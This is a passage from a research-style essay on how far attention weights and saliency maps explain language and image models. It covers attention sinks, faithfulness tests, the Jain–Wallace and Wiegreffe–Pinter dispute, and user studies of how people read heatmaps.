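The manager's heatmap has one colour per word, so its designer had to combine the heads' weights, for example by averaging them. If the model had only two heads, one might give a weight of 0.9 to clause 14 and 0.1 to the price, while the other did the reverse. Both averages would be 0.5, so the manager would see clause 14 and the price in the same colour and might conclude that the model had weighed them evenly, although neither head did. The heatmap would look the same if both heads had split their weight evenly.

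Averaging is more misleading because heads do different work. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes research on BERT in which some heads gave their weight to tokens at a fixed distance and others to words in a particular grammatical relation. Showing one head at a time avoids averaging, but someone has to choose which head to show. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 16,128 heads, and for almost any clause, someone who looks through enough of them can probably find one that highlights it.

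### Attention sinks

In many heads, most of the attention weight goes to a token that has hardly any meaning and contributes little content to the output. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The most common sink is the first token of the input, which is often a marker for the beginning of the text.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of the heads in the smallest Llama 3.1 model give the first token an average weight above 0.8. The share was 73% in the middle model and 78% in the largest. A map averaged over all of these heads would show a bright first token and a very pale contract.

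Softmax is a large part of the reason. It makes each row of weights add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. Putting it on a token with a short value vector adds almost nothing to the output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues show how this works in one head of Google's Gemma 7B. The head puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise on the beginning marker. So for most words, the red on the marker means the head is adding almost nothing.

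Idle heads seem useful because they stop tokens from blending into one another. Barbero and colleagues replaced "greatest" with "best" in a text and tracked how far the effects spread through Gemma. The effects spread much further when they removed the beginning marker. Small models trained on passages of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer passages developed strong ones.

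The content of the sink token hardly matters. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens, and finds that in Llama 2 the weight on the first token jumps at about the second layer. A designer can leave the first token out of a heatmap, as Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did with special tokens. This solves only part of the problem, because *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found further sinks in 11 families of models. These appear mainly in the middle layers, last for varying numbers of layers and take a smaller but still significant share of the weight. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that sinks can move between steps in language models that write by refining a whole passage over several steps. If one of these lesser sinks fell on a line break in clause 14, the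 manager could not tell from the colour that it was a sink.

Sinks also appear when models process images, where the attention map looks even more like a record of gaze. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about images. Some of the attention weight for the word "banana" fell on the banana, but some fell on patches unrelated to the word. These patches stayed in the same places when the word was "knife" or "cup", and most were in the background. When the researchers blocked all information from them, the model answered about as well as before. Blocking the same number of random patches made its answers much worse. A viewer who read the map as gaze might think the unrelated patches had interested the model.

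Some of these patches pass information to the rest of the image, so viewers can't simply learn to ignore them all. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses "attention sink" more broadly, for any position that attracts disproportionate weight from many tokens, and reports two kinds in a large vision transformer. Some sinks have value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal, and setting those vectors to zero hardly changed the model's representation of the image. Forcing the attention heads to put their weight elsewhere did change it, which fits the idea that these sinks are a place to put unneeded weight. Other sinks, mostly in deeper layers, have value vectors of ordinary length and add the same information to many parts of the image at once. The two kinds look identical on an attention map, so telling them apart requires other measurements.

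### What the word under the colour contains

Attention weights also become harder to interpret in deeper layers. Bastings and Filippova warned that the vector at a word's position may already contain information from other words, so a later head that puts weight on "notice" may actually be using information from "thirty".

For example, suppose a head in the second layer gives "notice" a weight of 0.6, and that in the first layer the position of "notice" drew 0.8 of its information from "thirty" and 0.2 from itself. Multiplying the weights along each path gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for "thirty" and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "notice". The second layer's map would colour "notice", although four fifths of what the head takes from that position came from "thirty". This calculation is rough because it ignores the lengths of the vectors and that each layer adds the heads' output to a token's existing vector,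 which preserves some of the original word.

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers, so the number of paths between two tokens is enormous. Barbero and colleagues also multiply the weights along every path and add the results, which they use to set an upper limit on how strongly one token can affect another. Other researchers have built this idea into displays. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that treats attention as a flow through all the layers. The method's scores agree better than raw attention weights do with the results of gradient methods and of removing words.

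### How saliency maps estimate influence

Saliency maps avoid some of these problems because they score each part of the input by its effect on an output, such as the probability that the model recommends signing. Gradient methods estimate this effect from very small changes to the numbers in a token's initial vector.

Measuring the effect of such small changes can miss a large effect. If the model already gives its recommendation a probability of 99.9%, a tiny change to clause 14 may barely affect that probability, even though deleting the clause would reverse the recommendation. Integrated Gradients, a popular method, therefore starts from a neutral input, such as blank text, and moves towards the real contract in small steps, combining the gradients along the way.

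Masking methods make large changes instead, by blanking out or removing whole words or clauses. But if clause 22 repeats the thirty-day period, removing either clause alone may have no effect, and both will look unimportant. SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing out credit, deals with this by considering parts of the text in many combinations. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this takes a lot of computing power when the text is long.

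*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for calling such scores faithful. They must correctly predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changes must be of a kind the model was trained on. Gradient methods fail the first condition because they describe the effects of tiny changes, while people reading the map have larger ones in mind. Masking methods usually fail the second. A contract with a clause masked out may be unlike anything in the training data, so a strange answer could result from the gap itself rather than from the loss of the clause. One solution is to train the model on texts with masked passages.

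### What faithfulness tests show

Researchers test a map's faithfulness indirectly because nobody has a list of the true causes of a model's output to compare it with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains the main tests and warns that they are not equivalent. To test comprehensiveness, researchers delete the words with the highest scores and see how far the prediction falls. To test sufficiency, they keep only those words and see whether the prediction holds. A third test checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and a neutral one. Some methods guarantee this sum by design, so they pass the third test even if they have other faults.

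The first two tests can give opposite results for the same map. Suppose a model advises against signing any contract that has either a short notice period or an unlimited price rise, and this contract has both. A map that marks only clause 14 does well on sufficiency because that clause alone leads to the same advice, but it does badly on comprehensiveness because removing the clause doesn't change the advice.

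Results also depend on how researchers delete words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies four tests to six language models and cautions that scores are comparable only if researchers delete words in the same way, since masking a word and replacing it can give different results. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses a related problem in tests that keep more of a word when its score is higher. A map with high scores everywhere preserves more of the text in these tests, which gives it an unfair advantage. The paper adjusts the scores so that every map preserves the same expected amount.

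A single test can still rank methods very clearly. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removed sentences from prompts in order of their scores and measured how fast the probability of the model's original answer fell. Building the scores into a graph gave better results than the five original methods in all 40 comparisons. A better result means only that a map picked out sentences whose removal had a larger effect, which doesn't make the map faithful.

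Müller and colleagues describe a 2023 study of image classification in which researchers compared maps of human eye movements with four kinds of saliency map. The eye-movement maps scored much higher for faithfulness to the model, even though the people had only been looking at the pictures and their eye movements could not have recorded anything about the model's computation. Presumably the people and the model relied on the same parts of the images. A heatmap can therefore pass this kind of faithfulness test by marking useful places, even if it has no connection with how the model used them.

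Attention weights tend to do worse on these tests than scores that also use gradients. In an early experiment, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith removed words in order of importance and counted how many they had to remove before the model's decision changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that they found that ranking words by attention weight and gradient combined predicted importance better than ranking by attention weight alone.

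### The dispute over attention as explanation

By the late 2010s, researchers often presented attention weights as showing a model's reasons. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this idea on models that classified texts and answered questions. Most were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. In recurrent networks, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradient scores was only about 0.37 for film reviews and 0.1 for posts about baseball and hockey, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 for both in simpler models that processed each word separately before the attention layer. The correlation is probably lower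 in recurrent networks because their vector for one word already contains information about its neighbours.

Jain and Wallace also argued that different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. They took a review that called a film "a waste of time". The model had rated it as almost certainly negative, with much of the attention on "waste". They then gave the same model new weights that favoured other words, including "was", and the prediction barely changed. Since "waste" and "was" could not both be the main reason, they concluded that highlighting either would mislead people. Shuffling the original weights at random also had little effect.

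Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence about weak correlations but not the argument from substitute weights. They replied that a model learns its attention weights together with everything else, so inserting invented weights for one review at a time doesn't show that any real model would produce them. They also thought Jain and Wallace had set too strict a standard, because attention offers "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", and a second possible explanation doesn't rule out the first.

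Their own experiments showed weaknesses in both sides' evidence. On two collections of news texts, models that gave every word the same weight did almost as well as models that had learned their weights (0.960 against 0.964 on one, 0.934 against 0.942 on the other). They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." When the weights don't affect a model's performance, substituting other weights makes no difference.

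To test whether learned attention weights carried real information, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler model that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.863 with equal weights. They also succeeded in training whole models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. These weights differed less from the originals than the ones Jain and Wallace had constructed, and the simpler model scored only 0.700 on the film reviews when it used them. On medical notes about anaemia, though, it did as well with these weights as with the originals.

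This exchange was about whether attention weights match importance in recurrent networks. A year later, Kobayashi and colleagues argued that they might not match in transformers, because a weight is only one of two factors in each contribution. Their measure improved on the attention map without abandoning attention. It was also better than raw weights at finding which German word a translation model had matched to each English one.

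Researchers have since moved towards changing the attention weights inside language models to see what happens. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the weight on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in four small models. This had no clear effect on two of the models, may have harmed a third, and helped and harmed the fourth by about equal amounts, even though these words help the models predict later ones. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words matter because of the information the model stores at their positions, whatever weight they receive. The evidence is thin in places, because they ran the two Llama models only twice and confirmed the rise in weight between tokens five places apart but measured the effects over much longer distances.

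Attention weights can still be informative when researchers compare them across many cases. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) asked ten models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X was false. In all ten, the share of attention on the false claim was higher on average when the model answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically reliable in nine. This pattern could help someone find questions that a model is likely to get wrong. It also suggests that red on an attention map is not a reliable sign of careful reading, since heavier attention here went with wrong answers. This is a correlation, so the extra attention may not have caused the mistakes.

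The dispute has mostly ended in a compromise. Many researchers now combine attention weights with other measures, often by multiplying them by gradients, and the *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* survey reports that such combinations generally work better than attention alone. Others still show the weights alone, but check them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents the sentences that received the most attention as a partial explanation of which laws apply to a case, then removes those sentences to see whether the prediction changes. In terms of the four claims about clause 14, an attention map is direct evidence of how one step of processing combined information, and a clue to influence that needs checking. Neither side treated the weights as evidence of purpose.

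### Gaze and attention maps, point by point

A person's eyes can fixate only one place at a time, but the largest Llama 3.1 model calculates attention weights in 16,128 heads for every token it processes. Each word it writes therefore has thousands of sets of weights, with no single equivalent of the place where a person is looking.

Looking also takes time. If the colleague spends a minute on clause 14, she can't spend that minute on clause 9, so her choice suggests that clause 14 seemed important or was hard to follow. A large attention weight, by contrast, takes no more computation than a small one, since a standard attention head calculates a score for every available pair of tokens. The weights in a head do add up to 1, so a weight of 0.7 on clause 14 leaves only 0.3 for everything else, but another head can still put 0.7 on clause 9.

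An attention head always has to put its weight somewhere, just as a person's open eyes always point somewhere, so an attention sink is a little like a blank stare. Most people have seen a blank stare and can often recognise one from the person's face, but a manager who has never heard of attention sinks has no reason to suspect one.

The experiments with moving displays showed that the order of looks can be informative, and it may help computers as well. In *Gaze-Guided Learning*, Li, Xue and Su (2025) recorded people's gaze as they viewed the 60,000 pictures in a standard collection, and stored each recording as a sequence of points. One image classifier got 81.2% of the test pictures right without gaze data. With the recordings as an extra input, it got 84.2% right using software designed to read them as a sequence, and 82.0% using simpler software. The classifier received people's gaze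 for the test pictures too, so some of the gain may come from those people having recognised the objects.

A model's attention also has an order, but it differs from the order of a person's gaze. The model's layers run one after another, and it calculates new weights for each token it writes, so an animated map could show which clauses received most weight as the model wrote each word of the recommendation. But when the model processes the contract, each layer handles all of the tokens in parallel, so its attention doesn't follow a path like the colleague's from clause 14 to the price and back.

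People's eyes usually reach an object before their hands do, and a model likewise calculates attention weights before it produces the word they contribute to. It then calculates new weights for the next word, whereas the colleague's long look at clause 14 may be part of a plan that lasts until next week's meeting. The model may also have a lasting tendency to object to short notice periods, but that tendency would lie in its learned parameters, and one set of attention weights would be weak evidence of it. If the designer made the map by averaging attention weights over a finished answer, the map comes after the whole answer.

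People can also choose where to look, and participants in Foulsham and Lock's experiment did so to mislead others. A model's input and learned parameters determine its attention weights. Ordinary training rewards the model for its output, regardless of how its attention map looks. A developer can add a reward for how the map looks, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did when they trained models to have unusual weights. A developer can therefore design a model whose attention map misleads, and a manager who discovered this should suspect the developer before the model.

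Finally, people sometimes look at something to show it to someone else, whereas an attention head's output normally goes only to other parts of the model.

Li and colleagues' classifier learned to associate people with the labels "bus" and "horse", because people often appeared in the training pictures of both. Its attention maps then highlighted passengers and riders, and it made mistakes. If a person kept looking at the rider, an observer might think that the rider interested them, but the model's map highlighted riders because of a coincidence in the training pictures.

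### Where people look and what they attend to

Gaze is only a rough guide to attention, so the comparison so far may overstate how well it works. People can attend to something without looking at it, as drivers do when they watch the road ahead but keep track of a cyclist beside them. Psychologists call this covert attention, and an eye tracker can't record it.

People can take in information from a picture without moving their eyes. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people questions about pictures, and most of the questions had two possible answers. In one condition, each picture appeared for only 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for an eye movement. People still answered 66.9% of the two-choice questions correctly, when guessing would give 50%. A heatmap of their gaze would have shown a single spot, though much of what they used may have been elsewhere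 in the picture. The glimpse probably helped a little less than the comparison with guessing suggests, because some questions hint at their answers. Models that answered without seeing the pictures got 49% to 60% right.

People can get the general content of a scene from a glimpse without attending to any particular part of it. A better sign of covert attention would be an improvement when people know in advance what to look for. Those who read the question before the glimpse scored only slightly higher, at 68.7%. When people could look for as long as they liked, reading the question first raised their score from 75.8% to 81.0%. Knowing what to look for helped most when people had time to move their eyes, which suggests that gaze reveals something about their purposes.

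Müller and colleagues point out that people also tend to look at the middle of a picture and at anything striking, even when these have nothing to do with the task. Their earlier research found that saliency maps resembled the areas people marked by hand more than the areas people looked at. Most studies have found only low to medium similarity between human maps and model maps of all kinds. Müller and colleagues note that this could mean the model uses the wrong parts of the image, the saliency method misrepresents the model, or people are mistaken about which parts matter.

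HumanVQA directly compares human gaze with maps from models. A webcam tracked the eyes of 20 people, who read the question before seeing the picture in some trials and only afterwards in others. The model maps were saliency maps made by masking, so the comparison doesn't cover attention weights. The researchers covered random parts of each picture, up to 2,000 times, and recorded how strongly the model favoured the correct answer each time. Areas that were visible when the model did well received high scores.

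Two of the four models in the main comparison process the picture separately from the question. Their maps were spread widely over the picture, like the gaze of people who hadn't yet read the question. The other two process the picture and question together. Their maps were concentrated on areas relevant to the question, like the gaze of people who already knew it. So the question seems to narrow both where people look and which parts of the picture affect these models' answers.

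Kang, Wang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They compared how widely each map was spread and didn't measure whether human and model maps covered the same places. The webcam was also imprecise. Calibration allowed errors of up to four degrees, about four centimetres at an ordinary viewing distance, and the smallest pictures were little more than six centimetres wide. When they made simpler maps for eleven models, only two closely related models had noticeably more concentrated maps. The other nine showed no consistent difference between models that process the question with the picture and models that don't.

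## Experiments on what people infer from a model's heatmap

The manager could draw conclusions from the second screen that the numbers behind it don't support. The most direct way to find out what people conclude would be to show them a map of a model's attention weights and ask what the model is trying to do. A short search of preprints found no study that does this, though one may exist in journals the search did not cover. Most researchers have instead used saliency maps of image classifiers and asked people to predict the model's answers, anticipate its mistakes or recognise what a highlighted piece of a picture shows.

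### Asking why Pacman moved

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) came closest to a direct test in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*. They trained a program to play Ms. Pacman, a video game in which a character eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase her. To make a saliency map, they covered one object at a time with the background colour and recalculated the program's estimate of the future reward from its move. Each object's shade on the map showed how much the estimate changed.

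Forty people watched five-second clips of the game. After each clip, they saw three frames of a saliency map and judged whether the frames came from that clip. If they thought so, they also had to explain Pacman's moves by their purpose (the paper's term is "teleological"), for example that she went up because she wanted more pellets and had to escape a ghost below her.

People did look at a model's saliency map and state a purpose. The paper lists the agreement between these explanations and the maps among its measures, but gives no results for the explanations. It reports only that people matched maps to clips correctly 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The explanations would have been weak evidence that people read purpose from the map anyway, because the question required a purpose and people had just watched Pacman move around a maze full of ghosts, which suggests purposes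 without any map.

In a second task, half of the participants saw saliency maps and half saw ordinary screenshots before predicting Pacman's next move. The groups did about equally well (58.0% and 56.5%), but their answers differed greatly in one trial. With screenshots, 75% expected Pacman to turn left, nearly always because of a cherry there. With maps, 60% correctly expected her to keep going down towards some pellets that appeared in dark shades. The maps seem to have drawn people away from what they would have done themselves, but they only had to guess that Pacman would head for the darkest objects to get this right. This was also one trial of ten, and in another the screenshots led to better predictions.

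A program trained to play Pac-Man has simply learned to maximise its reward, and its moves only sometimes fit the purposes that people find natural. Iyer and colleagues warn of the temptation to describe it as seeking pellets and avoiding ghosts.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) asked people without expertise to watch two programs play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and say what information each program mainly used. This question did not presuppose a purpose. One program had learned to rely on some extra green dots in the picture. Before seeing saliency maps, 67.7% of respondents thought it mainly used the ball, and afterwards the same percentage named the dots. The maps corrected a belief about what influenced the program, though everyone had first watched without them, so watching the game again may have helped a little.

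People do talk about a program's goals when they watch it move, though a finished heatmap has no movement to prompt such remarks. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), observers watched a program learn to cross a grid of tiles. Of their 264 statements, 23 were about its goals ("It is trying to avoid the ice") and 36 about what it knew.

If people attribute a purpose to a model after seeing its heatmap, the experiment's instructions might be responsible rather than the heatmap. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) told participants that a saliency map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) invited people to help discover how AI "thinks", and told them that the AI would never name the visual element they had to find but would give them three hints. Someone reading this could reasonably treat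 the pictures as messages from the AI.

### Reading a map by comparing it with one's own

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people start by expecting an AI to decide as they would themselves. In this account, when people see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer. They then shift their expectation towards the answer whose imagined map is most like the real one.

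Suppose an AI has labelled a photograph as either a quill or a toaster, and a viewer has to guess which. The theory expresses the viewer's belief with Bayes' rule, which an earlier section used for inferring intentions from gaze:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photograph, c is a label and e is the saliency map. P(c | x) is how likely the viewer thought, before seeing the map, that the AI had chosen label c. p(e | c, x) is how likely the viewer would be to give map e as a reason for that label. The denominator adds up the product of these two terms for every possible label, so that the viewer's beliefs total 1.

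The theory calculates p(e | c, x) from the similarity between the real map and the one the viewer would have drawn:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim)]

To calculate the similarity, sim, the researchers treat each map as a list of pixel values. They multiply the two lists pixel by pixel, add up the products, and divide by the product of the lists' magnitudes. The result is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. The number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar.

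For example, suppose the viewer first thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI chose "quill". The real map has a similarity of 0.8 to the one the viewer would have drawn for a quill and 0.2 to the one for a toaster. If λ is 4, the map is about 11 times as likely under "quill" as under "toaster", and the viewer's belief in "quill" rises from 40% to 88%. If λ were close to zero, the map would hardly change that belief.

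### The preregistered test

Yang and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and models, putting them on record before collecting the data. Their participants saw 89 photographs and chose which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. One of the labels was always correct, but the classifier had got 59 of the photographs wrong. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw saliency maps. Two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew around the parts of each photograph that mattered for the correct label or for the wrong one. The average drawing stood in for the map a viewer would have imagined.

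The results supported all six hypotheses. People without maps expected the classifier to choose the correct label 73% of the time, far more often than it did. Maps made people about 14 percentage points better at predicting its mistakes and about 3 points worse at predicting its correct answers. The formula contains no information about whether the classifier was right, yet it predicted nearly the same changes (12 points better and 2 points worse).

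The researchers also tested three altered versions of the formula. One ignored the maps, one compared them by adding up pixel differences, and one dropped the rule that a more similar map is always more likely. They fitted λ to 88 photographs at a time and predicted people's answers for the remaining one. The full formula predicted these answers better than any of the altered versions.

Across the photographs, the formula's predictions of how often people would be right had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often they were right. This analysis was not preregistered, and the correlation probably overstates the support for the theory, because the formula starts from the answers that other people gave to the same photographs without maps. Those answers alone might correlate well with the answers people gave with maps. The full formula's advantage over the version that ignored the maps (p =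 .006) is better evidence that people compare maps as the theory describes.

The evidence that people expect the AI to be like themselves is weaker. People without maps may have picked the correct label because they think AI is usually accurate, and the two expectations lead to different choices only when people are unsure of the answer or wrong about it. The drawings are also an imperfect record of people's own reasons. The researchers asked people to enclose the object for the correct label, but for the wrong label they asked for "the critical regions you believe the robot attended to", so those drawings were guesses about the robot's attention.

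### Projection without a mind

Yang and colleagues believe that people understand AI in the same way as any other agent. They cite research suggesting that we understand others by simulating them, and that we treat computers as social beings. But their formula has no term for what the AI wants or whether it has a mind. Viewers need only an opinion about what the photograph shows and which parts of it are evidence for each label. They could reason in the same way about a card with a hole in it, and would probably answer "quill" if the hole exposed a feather.

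The results therefore support the idea that people project their own reasons onto a marked place, which they could do without attributing a mind to the source. The researchers conclude something different, but their data can't show which conclusion is right, because they never varied what people believed about the source or asked whether it had a mind. An experiment like the one proposed earlier, which varies only what people are told about the source, could help to settle this.

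If the theory also applies to contracts, the manager's reading of clause 14 should depend on the manager's own view of it. Suppose the screen shows the red clause but not the model's recommendation. A manager who would cite the thirty days as a reason not to sign should conclude that the model advised against signing. One who sees the clause as a useful way out of a bad deal should conclude that it advised signing. Both would be guessing at the model's answer and what influenced it, without having to suppose that it had any aim concerning notice periods. Yang and colleagues point out, however, that their theory still needs testing on text. (A later section discusses how people misread heatmaps over text.)

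*See What I Mean?* (2025) describes a different way of interpreting a heatmap, using the example of one made from a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish. The most prominent red area first draws the viewer's attention. The viewer then works out what red means from what they know about heatmaps, and draws on their knowledge of the model, its data and the method behind the map. An overseer who knows little about these may have only their own reasons to fall back on, which is the starting point of the theory of projection.

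### Recognising pictures from highlighted pieces

If people read maps by comparing them with their own attention, they might find maps of human attention easier to use than maps from a model. Müller and colleagues compared the two in three experiments. They took 60 pictures of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and blacked out all but 5% of each. They chose the visible part in four ways: by where earlier viewers had looked, by what those viewers had outlined as most relevant, and by two kinds of saliency map from an image classifier, Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI divides a picture into regions and scores each by how much its pixels affected the classifier's answer.

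In the first two experiments, with 24 people each, participants read a word such as "windmill", saw a piece of a picture and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. In the first experiment, a wrong word could come from any other category, so people could often reject it on colour alone. In the second, it always came from the most similar category, such as "lighthouse" for a windmill. In the third, 32 of the same people rated from 1 to 10 how well each piece showed its category.

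| Pictures | Measure | Human gaze | Human drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Correct, experiment 1 | 97% | 96% | 88% | 91% |
| | Correct, experiment 2 | 96% | 96% | 85% | 93% |
| | Average rating | 9.4 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Rooms | Correct, experiment 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| | Correct, experiment 2 | 94% | 91% | 94% | 84% |
| | Average rating | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
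| Landscapes | Correct, experiment 1 | 90% | 88% | 89% | 82% |
| | Correct, experiment 2 | 87% | 90% | 85% | 81% |
| | Average rating | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

People did best overall with the pieces that humans had selected, but Grad-CAM did as well as human gaze for rooms, where it tended to pick out things like the dishes on a dining table. It did worse for objects because it often showed the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill but not the top. XRAI did fairly well for objects, but in rooms it often selected chair seats or computer screens, which looked like plain dark squares.

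Participants knew the study was about explaining AI, but not that people had selected some of the pieces, so the advantage of human selections must have come from what the pieces showed. In the experiments with cursors and dots described earlier, by contrast, the marks stayed the same and only the explanation changed.

These experiments measure how much usable information each piece contains, but they don't test whether people infer a purpose behind its selection. Someone can recognise the sails of a windmill without wondering who selected them or why. Even the pieces based on gaze don't represent ordinary looking, because the researchers had asked the earlier viewers to look deliberately at the relevant parts, an instruction the colleague who read the contract didn't have.

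Müller and colleagues also gave the pieces to the classifier. For pictures of objects, its top five guesses included the correct category 80% of the time with areas that people had outlined, 50% with XRAI, 35% with human gaze and 30% with Grad-CAM. People had found the outlined and gaze-based pieces about equally easy, so a piece that is clear to an overseer may be of little use to the model. The maps meant to explain the model also selected pieces that were less useful to it than the areas people outlined.

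### Predicting a model's answers and mistakes

Predicting a model's output is closer to an overseer's task, because it requires a belief about how the highlighted parts affect the output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether an image classifier would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 new pictures. For each picture, participants studied 12 similar examples, including some that the classifier had got wrong. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, but not for the new picture.

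People who saw the maps predicted the classifier correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't. This difference was barely significant (p = .045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. The maps had a much larger effect on what people thought the classifier used. Of the features mentioned by people with maps, 84% were ones that a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% for people without maps, who more often mentioned the background or colours.

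People had difficulty partly because they expected the classifier to be right, as Yang and colleagues also found. Participants predicted a correct answer in 67% of cases, but the classifier was correct in only 43%. People with maps were no more confident than people without them.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six kinds of saliency map in an online experiment. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of 723. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures shown without maps. While studying, some participants saw saliency maps, some saw no maps, and others saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier.

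In one task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong about half of the pictures, so people who relied on their own knowledge of the animals would predict its answers badly. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those without maps. Saliency maps can therefore help people stop assuming that a model decides as they would, at least when it uses something as easy to name as the background.

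Maps also helped, though less, with leaves from two plant families that beginners find hard to tell apart. None of the six methods helped with kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. The maps of striking areas did not reliably help in any task, so people learn from highlighting only if it reflects the model.

Colin and colleagues think the fox maps failed because a saliency map shows where the important features are but not what they are, the problem Achtibat and colleagues illustrated with the bird's head. In support of this, Colin's team found that maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two categories looked more alike. But there were only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could be responsible. Scores on a standard faithfulness test did not identify the maps that helped people most.

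Predicting a classifier's answers to new pictures goes beyond saying what influenced one answer, but people could do it by learning a rule such as "snow means wolf", without any belief about the classifier's purpose. They would need such a belief only to predict something the rule didn't cover, such as whether the classifier would use other signs of winter if the snow melted.

### When the maps add nothing

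Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, studied an object detector, a model that marks objects in pictures. Their 68 participants looked at street scenes and clicked on everything they thought the detector would mark as a vehicle, including things that were not vehicles. They then saw a scene in which a small block of visual noise hid part of a vehicle the detector had found, and judged whether the detector's output would change. Participants did both tasks before and after training in which they saw the detector's successes and mistakes. Half also saw saliency maps during training.

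Asking people to predict what happens when part of the vehicle disappears tests the influence claim more directly than asking them to predict the detector's answer. After training, people got better at this and at predicting when the detector would mark something that was not a vehicle, but not at predicting which vehicles it would miss. Saliency maps made no measurable difference to any of these results. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since nobody repeated the tasks without seeing the detector's output.

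The researchers also made human attention maps from participants' eye movements while they predicted the detector's behaviour. Participants never saw these maps. Removing the places people had looked at most lowered the detector's confidence about as much as removing the areas marked by the saliency maps. Qi and colleagues suggest that the saliency maps added little because people already looked at the features the detector used. This would also explain why maps helped so much with the huskies and wolves, where people and the classifier relied on different parts of the picture.

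Before training, people expected the detector to find and miss vehicles much as they did. Afterwards, they expected it to differ from them more, but their predictions of its overall performance were no more accurate, so learning that a model is different apparently doesn't tell people how it differs.

### Which claims the experiments tested

None of these studies measured judgments of location, because participants could see where the marks were. Most tested beliefs about what influenced the model's answer, although some did so only by having participants predict that answer.

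| Study | What people had to judge | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | Why Pacman moved, and where she would go next | Purpose, but with no results for the explanations; influence, through predictions |
| *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* | What information a program mainly used | Influence |
| Yang and colleagues | Which of two labels the AI had given | Influence, through predictions |
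| Müller and colleagues | Whether a piece of a picture matched a word | None directly; closest to processing |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Whether the classifier would find an animal, and what features it used | Influence |
| Colin and colleagues | Which label the classifier would give a new picture | Influence, through predictions |
| Qi and colleagues | What the detector would mark, and whether hiding part of a vehicle would matter | Influence |

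### Maps from a model with a known goal

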